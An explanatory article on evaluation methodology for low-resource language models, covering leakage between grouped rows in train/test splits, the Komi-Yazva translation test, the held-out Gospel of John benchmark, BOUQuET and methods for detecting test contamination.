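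Multilingual datasets have the same structure, because each source sentence appears in every language. If a researcher trains a classifier on English rows and tests it on Wolof ones, the English version of a test sentence must stay out of training too. The formula also applies to articles, where the siblings are neighbouring sentences. If the Hausa articles had ten sentences each and the team shuffled by row, 99.9% of the test sentences would have a neighbour in training. But a neighbour reveals much less about a test sentence than a copy does, so the share of affected rows doesn't measure how much the score rises.

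In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) measured how much scores on their own benchmark rose when related rows appeared in both the training and test sets. Eight language models each summarised the same 4,206 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, producing 33,648 rows. A small classifier then learned to predict a sentence's emotion from the emojis. When they shuffled the rows and put 80% into training, more than 99.99% of the test rows had a training row from the same sentence, with the same emotion label and often similar emojis. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.630. It was 0.598 with a grouped split, which keeps all eight rows for a sentence in the same set.

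The leak also changed which model ranked first, from Gemma-3-27B with the grouped rows to Mistral-Large with the shuffled ones. The top models were close enough for a small bias to reorder them. On a separate test of the same Bangla outputs, which had one row per sentence and so no siblings, the top three were within 0.004 of each other, and Gemma was third. The size of the bias is less certain. Sadab and Sakhawat found an inflation of about three points at a training share of 80%, but they also report only 1.7 to 2.3 points for shares between 50% and 90%. A fair estimate is two to three points.

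### Nine sentences in 17,942 rows

A Rwandan project for sorting patients' written complaints by urgency had a more extreme case. A program generated the million rows of its first corpus by adding interchangeable openings, time expressions and closing lines to 184 phrases. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports that one of the corpus's two evaluation splits never worked, because every evaluation row used a phrase that was also in training. The file documenting the split had recorded this 100% overlap from the day the project created it, but nobody acted on it because people read only two other fields, which correctly showed zero.

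Keeping each phrase on one side of the split would remove this leak, but it would also show how little independent material there is. In the second corpus, a single phrase about fever with a rash accounts for 446 rows, all labelled "urgent" because the phrase is. Another evaluation set in the project has 17,942 rows made from nine sentences. If a model gets 60% of them right and the rows are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.4 points. If all the rows made from a sentence are right or wrong together, there are only nine observations and the standard error is 16 points. The true standard error is somewhere between, since the project's classifier changed its answer for 31.5% of inputs when only the capitalisation changed. Bayizere's software counts sentences instead of rows and gives no verdict on this set.

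Grouping requires a record of which rows belong together, and software can't always reconstruct that record. The second corpus has most complaints in two versions, one for a patient ("I have a fever") and one for a relative ("he has a fever"). In Kinyarwanda the two can begin differently and share few whole words, so a program that looks for similar strings may treat them as unrelated. The people writing the sentences therefore have to record the underlying complaint as they write.

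### Fixing the test texts first

Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, faced a different overlap, between pretraining text and test articles. They built a corpus of 71,567 documents in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and made three labelled datasets from its news sources. They also wanted to pretrain some models further on the corpus before fine-tuning them, which could have exposed those models to the test articles, without their labels.

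They therefore chose the test texts first and computed a hash for each, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. They removed the 3,087 documents (4.3%) with a matching hash from the corpus before dividing the remaining 68,480 into training, development and test parts. A final check found none of the three datasets' test texts in the training part.

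This procedure is useful because of the order of its steps, and it removes only 4% of the corpus. Its weakness is that hashing detects only exact copies. If two sites publish the same story with one word changed, both versions pass. The final check also compares hashes, so it can't find such cases. The three test sets contain 5,714 texts, well above the 3,087 removed documents, so many texts must either belong to more than one test set or have had no exact match in the corpus. Texts without an exact match would include articles that differ slightly from their corpus version, for example after cleaning.

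### A leak that helps only one side

A zero-shot model doesn't use the training data, so replacing a grouped split with one that ignores the groups leaves its score the same, apart from chance differences between selections of test rows. The fine-tuned baseline's score rises because it has trained on rows from the same groups as the test rows. This makes the comparison unfair to prompting, and readers can't tell this from the results table.

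The Bashkir results show how little it can take. On the task of telling news from analysis, where one of the datasets has two classes of equal size, macro-F1 was:

| Model | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | fine-tuned | 0.736 to 0.748 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | zero-shot, English instructions | 0.679 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | zero-shot, Russian instructions | 0.657 |
| XLM-R | fine-tuned | 0.653 |
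| mBERT | fine-tuned | 0.650 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | zero-shot, Bashkir instructions | 0.580 |

XLM-R and mBERT are small multilingual models that researchers often use as baselines. With English instructions, the prompted model scores less than three points higher than either. If the split had leaked as much as the shuffled Bangla one, XLM-R would have scored about 0.684 and mBERT 0.681, and both would have beaten the prompted model. Arabov and Khaybullina would then have reported that fine-tuning even a small model beats prompting. Their zero-shot runs used only 100 test items, so the true ranking of the three models is uncertain either way.

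A leak of this size would matter less in the original MAFAND comparisons, where the gaps are wide. Adelani and colleagues tested M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, before and after fine-tuning on the news data. For translation from English, its chrF rose from 12.4 to 43.3 in Hausa, from 19.0 to 50.0 in Igbo and from 10.4 to 35.9 in Yorùbá. Most of that gain would remain even after a generous allowance for shared articles. In Swahili, chrF rose only from 47.7 to 56.4, although Swahili had by far the most training sentences. Adelani and colleagues attribute the strong zero-shot score to the larger amount of Swahili in M2M-100's own training data. The later dates of the test articles may also have held back the fine-tuned score, but only one language was cut in this way, so there is no other to compare it with.

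Few-shot prompts are a partial exception. Their solved examples usually come from the training part, so a sibling of the test item can end up in the prompt. This is unlikely if the researcher draws five examples at random from thousands, but likely if a program picks the examples most similar to each test item, because a sibling is often the most similar text available. Unlike a leaky split, contamination can raise the zero-shot score too.

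### Blind items for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama

Prompted models can still benefit from the test items if the person writing the prompt uses them. A development set reduces this problem. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, describes 600 English items that two translators are putting into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written varieties of Oshiwambo, a group of closely related Bantu dialects of Namibia and Angola. The benchmark is planned for release at the end of 2026. Anyone may use 420 of the items to write prompts, study errors or fine-tune a model. The other 180 are a blind set, and each system's headline score is its chrF++ on them.

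The 180 test items are "blind" in the sense that teams submitting results promise not to look at them while building their systems. The project will publish both parts with their translations. Küpers hopes the promise will keep teams from fitting their prompts to the test items and will slow contamination. Keeping the 180 translations on a private server could enforce the rule, but outsiders could then no longer check the scoring against the references. Küpers chose openness and plans to publish every system's output item by item.

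A fixed random seed makes the selection reproducible, and the selection preserves the mixture of sentence lengths, subjects and grammatical features. It does not group items by the person they came from. About 180 of the 600 items are paraphrases of questions that people sent to a WhatsApp assistant, with at most three per person. If the selection is otherwise random and a blind item comes from someone with three items, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is open, by the same formula with r at 0.7. Each item is a different question, so the open ones probably reveal little about the blind ones.

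The blind set is 30% of the items instead of the more usual 20% because the benchmark also labels eleven grammatical and stylistic features, such as negation and noun-class agreement, and most of these features would have too few blind items at 20%. Even at 30%, most features have about nine, so Küpers treats their scores as hints about where a system fails. He expects that differences of less than about three chrF++ points in the headline score will often be indistinguishable from chance.

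In the project's own runs, every language model will get the same public zero-shot prompt, so the blind set matters most for outside teams that tune prompts or fine-tune models before they submit. If such a team keeps its promise, its system may do better on the 420 open items than on the 180 blind ones, and the gap roughly indicates how closely it has fitted the open items. A team that tunes on all 600 will do well on both parts, with no such gap.

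## Komi-Yazva: a test built on 457 sentences

Küpers can hold back 180 items because translators are still producing text for his benchmark, but Komi-Yazva has almost no text to hold back. It is a Uralic language of the Perm region in Russia, related to the larger Komi-Zyrian and Komi-Permyak. Estimates of the number of speakers range from 200 to about 2,000, and the first printed book in the language, a school primer, appeared in 2003. In *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol*, Parshakov (2026) built what he believes is the first parallel corpus of Komi-Yazva and Russian and used it to test how well ten language models translate into Russian.

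### One book, 74 stories

The text comes from *Komi-Yazvinsky Dialect*, a monograph that the linguist V. I. Lytkin published in 1961 after fieldwork among speakers. Parshakov digitised its narratives and aligned them by hand with their Russian translations, producing 457 sentence pairs from 74 stories. The stories average 6.18 pairs each and range from 1 to 75. The sentences are short, averaging about 5.6 words in Komi-Yazva and 5.9 in Russian, so the Komi-Yazva text has some 2,500 words in total. Every pair is labelled with its story number, and most of the test's design depends on that number.

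Parshakov offers the corpus for evaluation because it is far too small to train a translation system from scratch. He thinks it can support relative claims about unseen stories of this kind: which model translates better, how much a few examples help, and how often a model returns something unusable. He rules out conclusions about Komi-Yazva translation in general, connected text, readiness for real use, and a model's overall multilingual ability. The test also covers only translation from Komi-Yazva, so it doesn't measure how well a model writes the language.

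### From a sentence to a score

Parshakov divides the corpus into five parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn while the other four supply the solved examples. This procedure, cross-validation, lets all 457 sentences serve as test items. He uses scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* to keep each story within a single fold, which keeps neighbouring sentences out of a test sentence's prompt. Each fold has 91 or 92 sentences.

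The folds are equal in size, so the one with the 75-sentence story has room for only 16 or 17 other sentences and is nearly a test on that story alone.

For each test sentence, a program searches the Komi-Yazva side of the other four folds for the 4 or 8 most similar sentences. It compares sequences of three to five characters and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. Because whole words don't have to match, the search suits a language with many word forms and unsettled spelling. The search has no random element, so every model gets the same examples for the same sentence.

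The English instruction casts the model as a professional translator, asks it to "Translate from Komi-Yazvin to Russian", and ends with "No explanations. No quotes. No extra lines." The examples follow as labelled pairs, and the test sentence comes last, with the Russian line left blank. In the zero-shot condition, the only hint is the language's name, and "Komi-Yazvin" is a less common form of it, which may have slightly lowered some models' scores. The prompt also leaves out the neighbouring sentences. Uralic languages have no grammatical gender, but Russian past-tense verbs mark it, so a model given one sentence of a story must sometimes guess whether the subject is a man or a woman.

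Parshakov ran the ten models through one interface, at temperature zero (the model always takes its most likely next word), with at most 512 tokens of output and with hidden reasoning switched off. Translating 457 sentences under three conditions with ten models gave 13,710 translations. A program checked each one and rejected outputs that copied the source, continued the prompt's pattern of labelled pairs, weren't in Russian, transliterated or glossed the sentence, or added comments or formatting. Parshakov retried connection errors separately so that they didn't count as translation failures. If an output was still malformed after further attempts, he recorded it as a failure.

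He ranks the models by chrF and reports three other measures. BLEU is less suited to this corpus because it rewards matching sequences of up to four words, and changing the third word of a six-word sentence breaks every four-word match. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. Lower is better, and a wordy output can score above 100. The last measure is a grade from an LLM judge, a language model that assesses other models' output, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

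### Scores with and without examples

Averaged over the ten models, chrF was 19.7 with no examples, 31.6 with four and 33.0 with eight. The last column shows failures out of 457 sentences, calculated by multiplying Parshakov's averages per fold by five.

| Model | 0 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | All three pooled | Failures with 0 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 49.2 | 16 |
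| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 40.0 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 21.4 | 39.2 | 42.5 | 34.5 | 117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.3 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 23.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.6 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14.3 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 27.3 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.2 | 23.3 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 0 |
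| Qwen3 30B A3B | 13.1 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 18.6 | 0 |

Parshakov's main ranking uses scores averaged over three prompting conditions: 49.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27.3 for GPT-5.4. None of these is a zero-shot score. Averaging hides how much the gap between Gemini and Claude depends on the number of examples in the prompt. Gemini leads by 15.8 points without examples and by 5.6 with eight, compared with about 9 in the pooled scores.

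Seven of the ten models score between 13 and 17 without examples. Fluent Russian on the wrong subject would probably score about the same, since any two Russian texts share many short sequences of letters. The judge's grades for these models are also low, mostly averaging 1.2 to 1.4 per fold, against 1.7 to 2.1 for Claude.

Gemini's score of 45.0 without examples is higher than Claude's with four. Gemini may have learned enough Komi-Zyrian or Komi-Permyak in pretraining to read Komi-Yazva, their smaller relative. Contamination is also possible, because the book has been in print since 1961 and a scan of it in the pretraining text would have included the test sentences beside their translations. A score of 45 is far below what a model that had fully memorized the translations would get, but partial memorization could produce it. Parshakov's results can't separate the two explanations, though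 a test on a few dozen new sentences from living speakers might.

Four examples raised every model's score by at least 8 points, except Gemini's, which rose by 5.3. Going from four examples to eight added 3.4 points for Grok and less for the others, and DeepSeek lost 0.9. Parshakov concludes that most of the benefit comes from moving beyond zero-shot, and the figures support this for up to eight examples. But the full pool of about 365 pairs is about 4,200 words, which would fit in a single prompt for any of these models, and the plateau between four and eight examples is little evidence of how they would score with the whole pool.

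He also suggests that the relevance of the examples matters more than their number. Earlier studies he cites found that similar examples worked better than random ones, but his own experiment has no condition with random examples, so it can't show how much of the 12-point gain comes from the search. The examples also come from the same book as the test sentences, and probably from the same translator, so they may teach a model the phrasing of Lytkin's Russian along with some Komi-Yazva. Keeping stories whole doesn't prevent that.

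### Where the metrics and the failures change the comparison

Gemini ranks first, Claude second and Grok third on all four measures. The order below them varies by measure. GPT-5.4 is fourth on chrF, BLEU and the judge's grades but sixth on TER. DeepSeek is in the middle on chrF but last on TER, with 156 against 100 for the next worst.

DeepSeek also accounts for most of the worsening in mean TER, from 85.1 with four examples to 96.1 with eight, while chrF, BLEU and the judge's grades all improved slightly. In Parshakov's results by model, DeepSeek's TER went from 137 to 221, which accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the average, and five of the ten models improved on TER. Parshakov reads the mixed averages as a sign that larger prompts help on some criteria and not on others, but it is more likely that one model occasionally failed to stop. A TER of 221 requires some outputs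 far longer than their references. The extra 84 points amount to about 2,300 words over the whole corpus, which ten or so runaway outputs near the 512-token limit could supply.

The judge's ranking agrees closely with chrF's, which Parshakov finds encouraging. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, probably reads Komi-Yazva no better than GPT-5.4 does without examples. It would therefore have to rely on the Russian reference, as chrF does. Parshakov got nearly the same order with other judges, but they were also GPT models.

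Unusable outputs were rare except from Grok and Gemini. Grok failed on 117 of the 457 sentences without examples, and on 3 or 4 with them. Parshakov reports that the average number of usable outputs rose from 443 to 454 when examples were added, but this was mostly because of Grok, which produced 117 of the 137 zero-shot failures. Gemini failed on 16 to 26 sentences in each condition, and examples didn't help.

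How much failed outputs affect the results depends on whether they count as zero or are left out of the average. If Grok's 21.4 covers only its usable outputs, scoring the failures as zero would lower it to about 15.9, just below GPT-5.4's 16.4, and GPT-5.4 would take third place. On the same assumption, Gemini's lead over Claude with eight examples would shrink from 5.6 points to about 3.5. Leaving failures out can also inflate a model's score if it fails mainly on the sentences that are hardest for it.

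The check is deliberately strict, and Parshakov acknowledges that a person could recover some of the rejected outputs. For example, the check rejects a correct translation followed by a note on one of its words, even though a reader would find the output useful. He recommends that later work separate formatting failures from translation failures.

### What 457 sentences are worth

Sentences from one story share characters, vocabulary and a narrator, so a model that does badly on one is more likely to do badly on the next. The standard error formula for independent items therefore gives too low a value. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he accounted for questions that share a passage.

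Parshakov deals with this by bootstrapping whole stories. The program draws 74 stories at random from the 74, with repeats allowed, computes the score on that selection, and does this many times. The spread of the scores gives the confidence interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a ready-made function for this bootstrap that works on any test with grouped items. Parshakov's tables show the spread between folds, not these intervals, but one can estimate the effect of the grouping by hand.

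Medical researchers meet the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

Here n is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 (items in a group are no more alike than any others) to 1 (all items in a group give the same result). The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, which gives the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

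Nobody has published the intraclass correlation (ρ) for translation scores within Komi-Yazva stories, so any value is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, and 0.1 is a reasonable middle value. With an average of 6.18 sentences per story, the design effect is 1 + 5.18 × 0.1 = 1.52, so the 457 sentences are equivalent to about 457 / 1.52 ≈ 300 independent ones.

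That calculation treats all stories as equally long. For unequal groups, Rutterford and colleagues replace n with the average of the squared group sizes divided by the average size, which gives long stories more weight. Parshakov doesn't list the length of every story, but the 75-sentence one is enough to set an upper limit on the effective sample size. If the other 73 stories all had the same length, 5.23 sentences, n would be (75² + 73 × 5.23²) / 457, or 16.7. The design effect would then be 2.57 and the effective sample size 178. Since the other stories vary in length, the true effective sample size is lower.

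| Assumed ρ | All stories equal | One story of 75, the rest equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 457 | 457 |
| 0.05 | 363 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 301 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 110 |

At ρ = 0.1, the long story provides about as much information as nine independent sentences, yet it makes up 16% of the corpus and hence of the score. Giving it less weight would bring the effective sample size back up to as much as 277, but the score would no longer weight all sentences equally.

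The long story also makes the resampled intervals less trustworthy. It is missing from about 37% of the random selections, and when it is drawn twice it makes up over a quarter of the selected sentences. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that many methods for grouped data work poorly when one group is much bigger than the others. Parshakov advises caution with the intervals for a corpus this small.

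Comparisons between models are more reliable than single scores, because every model translates the same sentences. Miller recommends computing the difference item by item and then its standard error, so that difficulty common to both models cancels out. With eight examples, the judge's average grades for the five folds were 3.09, 3.33, 2.88, 3.20 and 2.75 for Claude, and 2.92, 3.21, 2.79, 3.12 and 2.43 for Grok. Claude's mean lead is 0.16. Treating the two sets of grades as unrelated gives that lead a standard error of 0.17, which makes it look like chance. But both models' grades rose and fell on the same folds, so the standard error of the five differences is only 0.04, and Claude was ahead in all five. Five folds are few, and one of them is mostly a single story, but the lead over Grok is probably real.

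The same can't be assumed for the lower half of the table, where six models are within five points of each other on pooled chrF, and Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are 0.01 apart. Chandrahas re-examined a ranking of nine models on an English test with 14,042 questions and, after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours could be chance. The Komi-Yazva test compares ten models, which makes 45 pairs, on a few hundred sentences.

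### One reference and no outside yardstick

Each sentence has a single Russian reference. Russian word order is flexible and a narrative verb usually has several good translations, so a model can lose many points on a six-word sentence for a choice that a reader would accept. This lowers every model's score, though it may lower a score less if the model's phrasing happens to resemble the book's. Competent speakers of both languages could judge such cases, but no human graded the outputs, and with so few speakers it would be hard to find many graders.

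Parshakov switched hidden reasoning off so that models wouldn't use up their output limit on it and would be easier to compare. Several of the ten models can reason at length before answering, which seems suited to translating from a handful of examples, since the model has to compare word endings across sentences and infer their meanings. In his literature review, he reports that reasoning models refuse less often when asked to translate endangered Uralic languages. The scores therefore apply only to the models with reasoning off, and the ranking might change with it on.

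Finally, the comparison doesn't include a dedicated translation system. Shanshin (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Open-Source Models for Russian-Kazakh Translation*, tested open models without task-specific training and got the best results from the language-specific approach. Kazakh has far more speakers and text than Komi-Yazva, so the finding may not carry over. The 457 Komi-Yazva sentences are too few to train such a system, but researchers have gathered parallel text for the larger Komi varieties, and a system trained on that could attempt these stories without further training. Gemini's score of 45.0 shows that it translates from Komi-Yazva better than the other nine models do, but without such a baseline, we don't know whether a small system built for Komi would do better.

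## The Gospel of John as a translation test

The Komi-Yazva test uses one book with a parallel translation. For many other languages, that one book is the Bible. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes it as the most translated text in existence, and at least part of it is available in over 2,000 languages. Translators keep its chapter and verse numbers, so a program can pair John 3:16 in one language with John 3:16 in any other, whereas Parshakov had to align his stories by hand. *The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines et al., 2023) offers Bible translations both as data and as a benchmark for low-resource languages. Some translations have restrictive licences, but these are far less common than for most literary works.

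In *FineWeb2*, 70% of the language collections come mostly from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Manual checks of text in over 500 languages showed that many of the collections contained almost nothing else. This is partly because little other text is online, and partly because the language identification software was often trained on only the Bible in a given language, so it probably recognises scripture more easily than a chat message. The Bible, which suits a translation test best, is therefore also the text that a language model is most likely to have been trained on.

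### One book held back

Meta's Omnilingual MT systems translate from more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, OMT-LLaMA and OMT-NLLB, both developed from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 models. The training text included Bible translations in about 1,600 languages, but the researchers held back the Gospel of John to use as a test.

The test uses a Gospel because the test book has to exist in as many languages as possible, and the four Gospels are the most widely translated books of the Bible. It uses John because John differs most from the other three. Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same episodes in similar words, so training on Matthew and Mark would already expose a system to much of Luke.

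The test covers 1,561 language varieties. A system translates John's verses into or from English, and the researchers compare the output with the published verse. The test is zero-shot for the general-purpose models, which get a short instruction naming the two languages and no solved examples. Meta also tests on two smaller benchmarks, FLoRes+ (an extended FLORES-200) and BOUQuET. The three benchmarks cover 1,714 varieties in total, and the counts imply that at least 1,312 of these appear only in the Bible test.

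Alastruey and colleagues estimate that about 30% of John's verses are close in meaning to verses in other books of the Bible. Their example is "If you will ask anything in my name, I will do it", which resembles a verse in Matthew about receiving whatever one asks for in prayer. John has about 880 verses, so some 260 have a close match in the books used for training. If a system scored 40 on the other 620 verses and 50 on those 260, its overall score would be 43, three points higher than its score on the unfamiliar verses.

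A three-point gain can decide a comparison, because a system that wasn't trained on the other books in that language gains nothing from the matches. Reporting scores for the two groups of verses separately would show how large the effect is, but it wouldn't remove everything that John shares with the training books. The remaining 620 verses still repeat the names and vocabulary of those books and often come from the same translators, although holding out a whole book keeps neighbouring verses together, as a split by document does.

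### How the verses reach a model

Holding John back controls only for the training that Meta did for this project. The Llama 3 models and their competitors had already learned from a huge amount of other text. Alastruey and colleagues concede that models have probably trained on the entire Bible, but they use the test anyway because it is the best signal they can get for so many languages. Contamination can come from the test text itself, the same verses in other languages, or paraphrases elsewhere in the Bible.

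If a model's training data includes John in the test language, the model can reproduce a verse instead of translating it. This mainly inflates scores for translation into that language. If a language has one online Bible and little else, the text may appear only a few times in the training data, so the model may have memorized only part of it.

Prior exposure to the same verses in other languages is harder to rule out, because John in English must appear many times in nearly every large model's training data. A model translating into English may need to understand only enough of the source to identify the verse and recall its English text. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of recall with FLORES-200. It compared Bloomz, a multilingual model fine-tuned on FLORES, with a Llama model of similar size that had no reported FLORES training. Both models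 translated between all pairs of 15 languages.

On FLORES, Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. It scored close to zero when translating other English texts into those three, so it had memorised the FLORES sentences without learning to translate. It didn't need to know the source language well either. When translating from Ewe and Maori, which weren't among its training languages, it still scored above 10 into a few languages, higher than Llama.

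Tan and colleagues then gave Bloomz distorted source sentences, which Llama had produced by translating from a third language. Some shared almost no wording with the originals, yet Bloomz's Tamil output still scored 20 to 60. The names had often survived the distortion. When the researchers replaced all the names in undistorted sentences, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 points. Llama lost about 10, and even a model that had not memorized the text would lose points because the reference translations kept the old names, so only part of Bloomz's loss is evidence of memorization. John has many names that help identify a verse. Nicodemus, for example, appears in only a few passages.

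Memory can also pass from a translation back to the original. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on English multiple-choice questions, adding Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions. They then tested the models on the English originals:

| Model | Accuracy with no Arabic test questions | Accuracy with all of them |
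|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Some of the gain may come from extra practice with the format, since Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing. The effect was mixed on a second task, which supplies the passage containing the answer along with the question. Even so, a team that wants to test on John has to keep it out of the training data in every language.

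Paraphrases of John include matching verses in other books of the Bible and the many English versions of each verse. Holding John out leaves the matching verses in the training data. Models can also recall text that has been reworded. When Llama paraphrased the Vietnamese FLORES sentences before Bloomz translated them into Tamil, Bloomz still scored 62 BLEU.

### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training text for the test items. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) describes a search of the Korean part of FineWeb2 for newly collected Korean maths questions. This method requires access to the training text, and most developers disclose little about theirs. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Only three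 reported any test for contamination, and none of the eight closed models disclosed the mix of languages in its training text. A search for matching wording also misses translations. For the Bible, it would find the text almost everywhere but would not show how much the model remembers.

Other methods test the model itself. In a completion test, the researcher gives the model part of an item, such as the first half of a verse, and checks whether its output supplies the rest. In a likelihood test, the researcher checks for suspiciously confident predictions, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Abbas and colleagues tried one test of each kind, in English, on models they had trained on Arabic questions. The completion test gave a clear signal mainly for Llama. On the multiple-choice questions, the likelihood test scored 0.33 to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

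The next check was how often a model gave the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen, the share rose from 9% to 80% when half of the Arabic test questions were in its training data. Mistral gained the most accuracy, but its consistency changed only modestly. A model can also give consistent answers to questions it has not seen.

Uppadhyay and colleagues measured contamination across nine multilingual datasets and seven recent models. They had a large language model rewrite each item nine times, then used a statistical test to check whether the model under study did better on the original than on the rewritten versions. They flagged a combination of model and language when the p-value was below 0.05. They flagged 67.9% of combinations for PAWS-X, a paraphrase dataset from 2019, and 45.5% for MGSM, a set of maths problems from 2022. They flagged none for MILU, a set of Indian-language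 exam questions from late 2024.

The test flagged 15 of 1,252 combinations (1.2%) for FLORES, although earlier studies using other methods had judged all seven models they examined to be contaminated. At a threshold of 0.05, an exactly calibrated test would flag about 63 by chance even if every model were clean. The test must therefore be stricter than its threshold suggests and may miss real cases, so the low figure doesn't rule out contamination with FLORES.

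Uppadhyay and colleagues also gave the models a quiz in which they had to pick each original item from among versions where GPT-4.1 had replaced some words with synonyms. Random guessing would score 20%. On AfriMGSM, a version of MGSM for African languages, the models averaged 45.7% in English and 15.3% in the other languages. This gap is weak evidence of less contamination in African languages, because the Amharic decoys differed from the originals by only 5.8%, which made the quiz nearly unsolvable. The quiz prompt also names the dataset, and changing only that name from AfriMGSM to MGSM moved one model's score on the same 100 English questions by 23 points.

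They warn that low measured contamination in a low-resource language may only reflect a weak detection method. This is especially relevant to John because both of their methods need a model that can reword text faithfully in the test language. Alastruey and colleagues found that general-purpose models produce nearly random output in all but the 300 to 400 languages of the Bible test that they handle best.

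Comparison with newly written text avoids that dependence, but it requires people who can write the language. In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) took 200 FLORES sentences containing several names and had GPT-5.5 move each one to a new setting while keeping its structure, so a sentence might mention a Nigerian politician instead of an American one. For each of 27 combinations of language and place, a person who knew both languages and had lived in the place accepted or corrected the new sentences. This took 4 to 12 hours per combination.

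Chen and colleagues then had 32 open models translate the old and new versions into English. Most models' BLEU scores changed by less than two points, but two models' scores fell by more than eight, which suggests that they had overfitted to FLORES. The researchers also counted words from the old reference that wrongly appeared in translations of the new sentence. A similar test for John could rename Nicodemus and Galilee and check whether a model restores the original names.

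### BOUQuET: text written for the test

*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) uses new text instead of altering old text. Linguists wrote 1,750 sentences, 250 each in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, and supplied the English translations. Later work at Meta lists Egyptian Arabic as an eighth source language. The sentences form paragraphs in eight domains: fiction, dialogue, social media posts, comments on them, how-to guides, other web pages, opinion pieces and a miscellaneous group. A checklist required varied word orders, tenses, grammatical persons and levels of formality, as well as slang and emojis.

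BOUQuET's translators receive notes on who is speaking and in what tone, which they need when English "you" could be singular or plural, polite or familiar. They can also work from a language other than English, which helps with languages like Guarani, since few people speak both Guarani and English but many speak Guarani and Spanish. Agencies that relied only on English charged more and delivered worse translations. By 2026, BOUQuET covered 275 language varieties from 56 families, and volunteers had done all the translation for 18 of the varieties. It includes 53 varieties with fewer than 1,000 parallel texts (mostly single sentences) available for training, while the Bible test includes four.

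The next table gives OMT-LLaMA's average xCOMET scores after its final training step. xCOMET is a trained model that rates translations from 0 to 1. "Scarce" varieties have fewer than 40,000 parallel texts, about the size of a Bible plus one small source.

| Test | Varieties | Share scarce | Domains | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel of John | 1,561 | 83% | 1 | 0.689 | 0.661 |
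| FLoRes+ | 213 | 16% | 3 | 0.747 | 0.541 |
| BOUQuET, single sentences | 275 | 37% | 8 | 0.741 | 0.616 |

When translating from English, OMT-LLaMA scores highest on John, even though most of the languages in that test are low-resource. Scores usually fall sharply for such languages. On BOUQuET, the same model's chrF++ from English falls from 60.7 for languages with the most parallel text to 18.8 for those with between 1,000 and 40,000 texts. The most likely explanation for the high score on John is that the model had trained on the rest of the Bible in the same languages, and it may also have memorised some of John. The metric may also contribute, since xCOMET is less reliable for languages that are poorly represented in its training data and often fails to detect output in the wrong language.

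BOUQuET will eventually end up in models' training data because Meta publishes it openly, although Andrews and colleagues planned to keep 522 development sentences hidden at first. The results for Bloomz suggest that a model that had memorised only the English side could score higher when translating into English from any of the other languages.

### Scripture, news and conversation

Alastruey and colleagues describe the language of Bible translations as often very old and formal. They think a model can safely learn to understand such text, but that learning to write from it would produce unnatural style and errors. The MAFAND results are consistent with this, since models trained only on religious text did far worse on news. The Gospel of John does not mention elections, vaccines or phone numbers, and it contains no slang. A high score on John shows that a model can understand or imitate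 scripture in a language, but it is weak evidence of how well the model handles news and even weaker evidence of how well it handles casual conversation.

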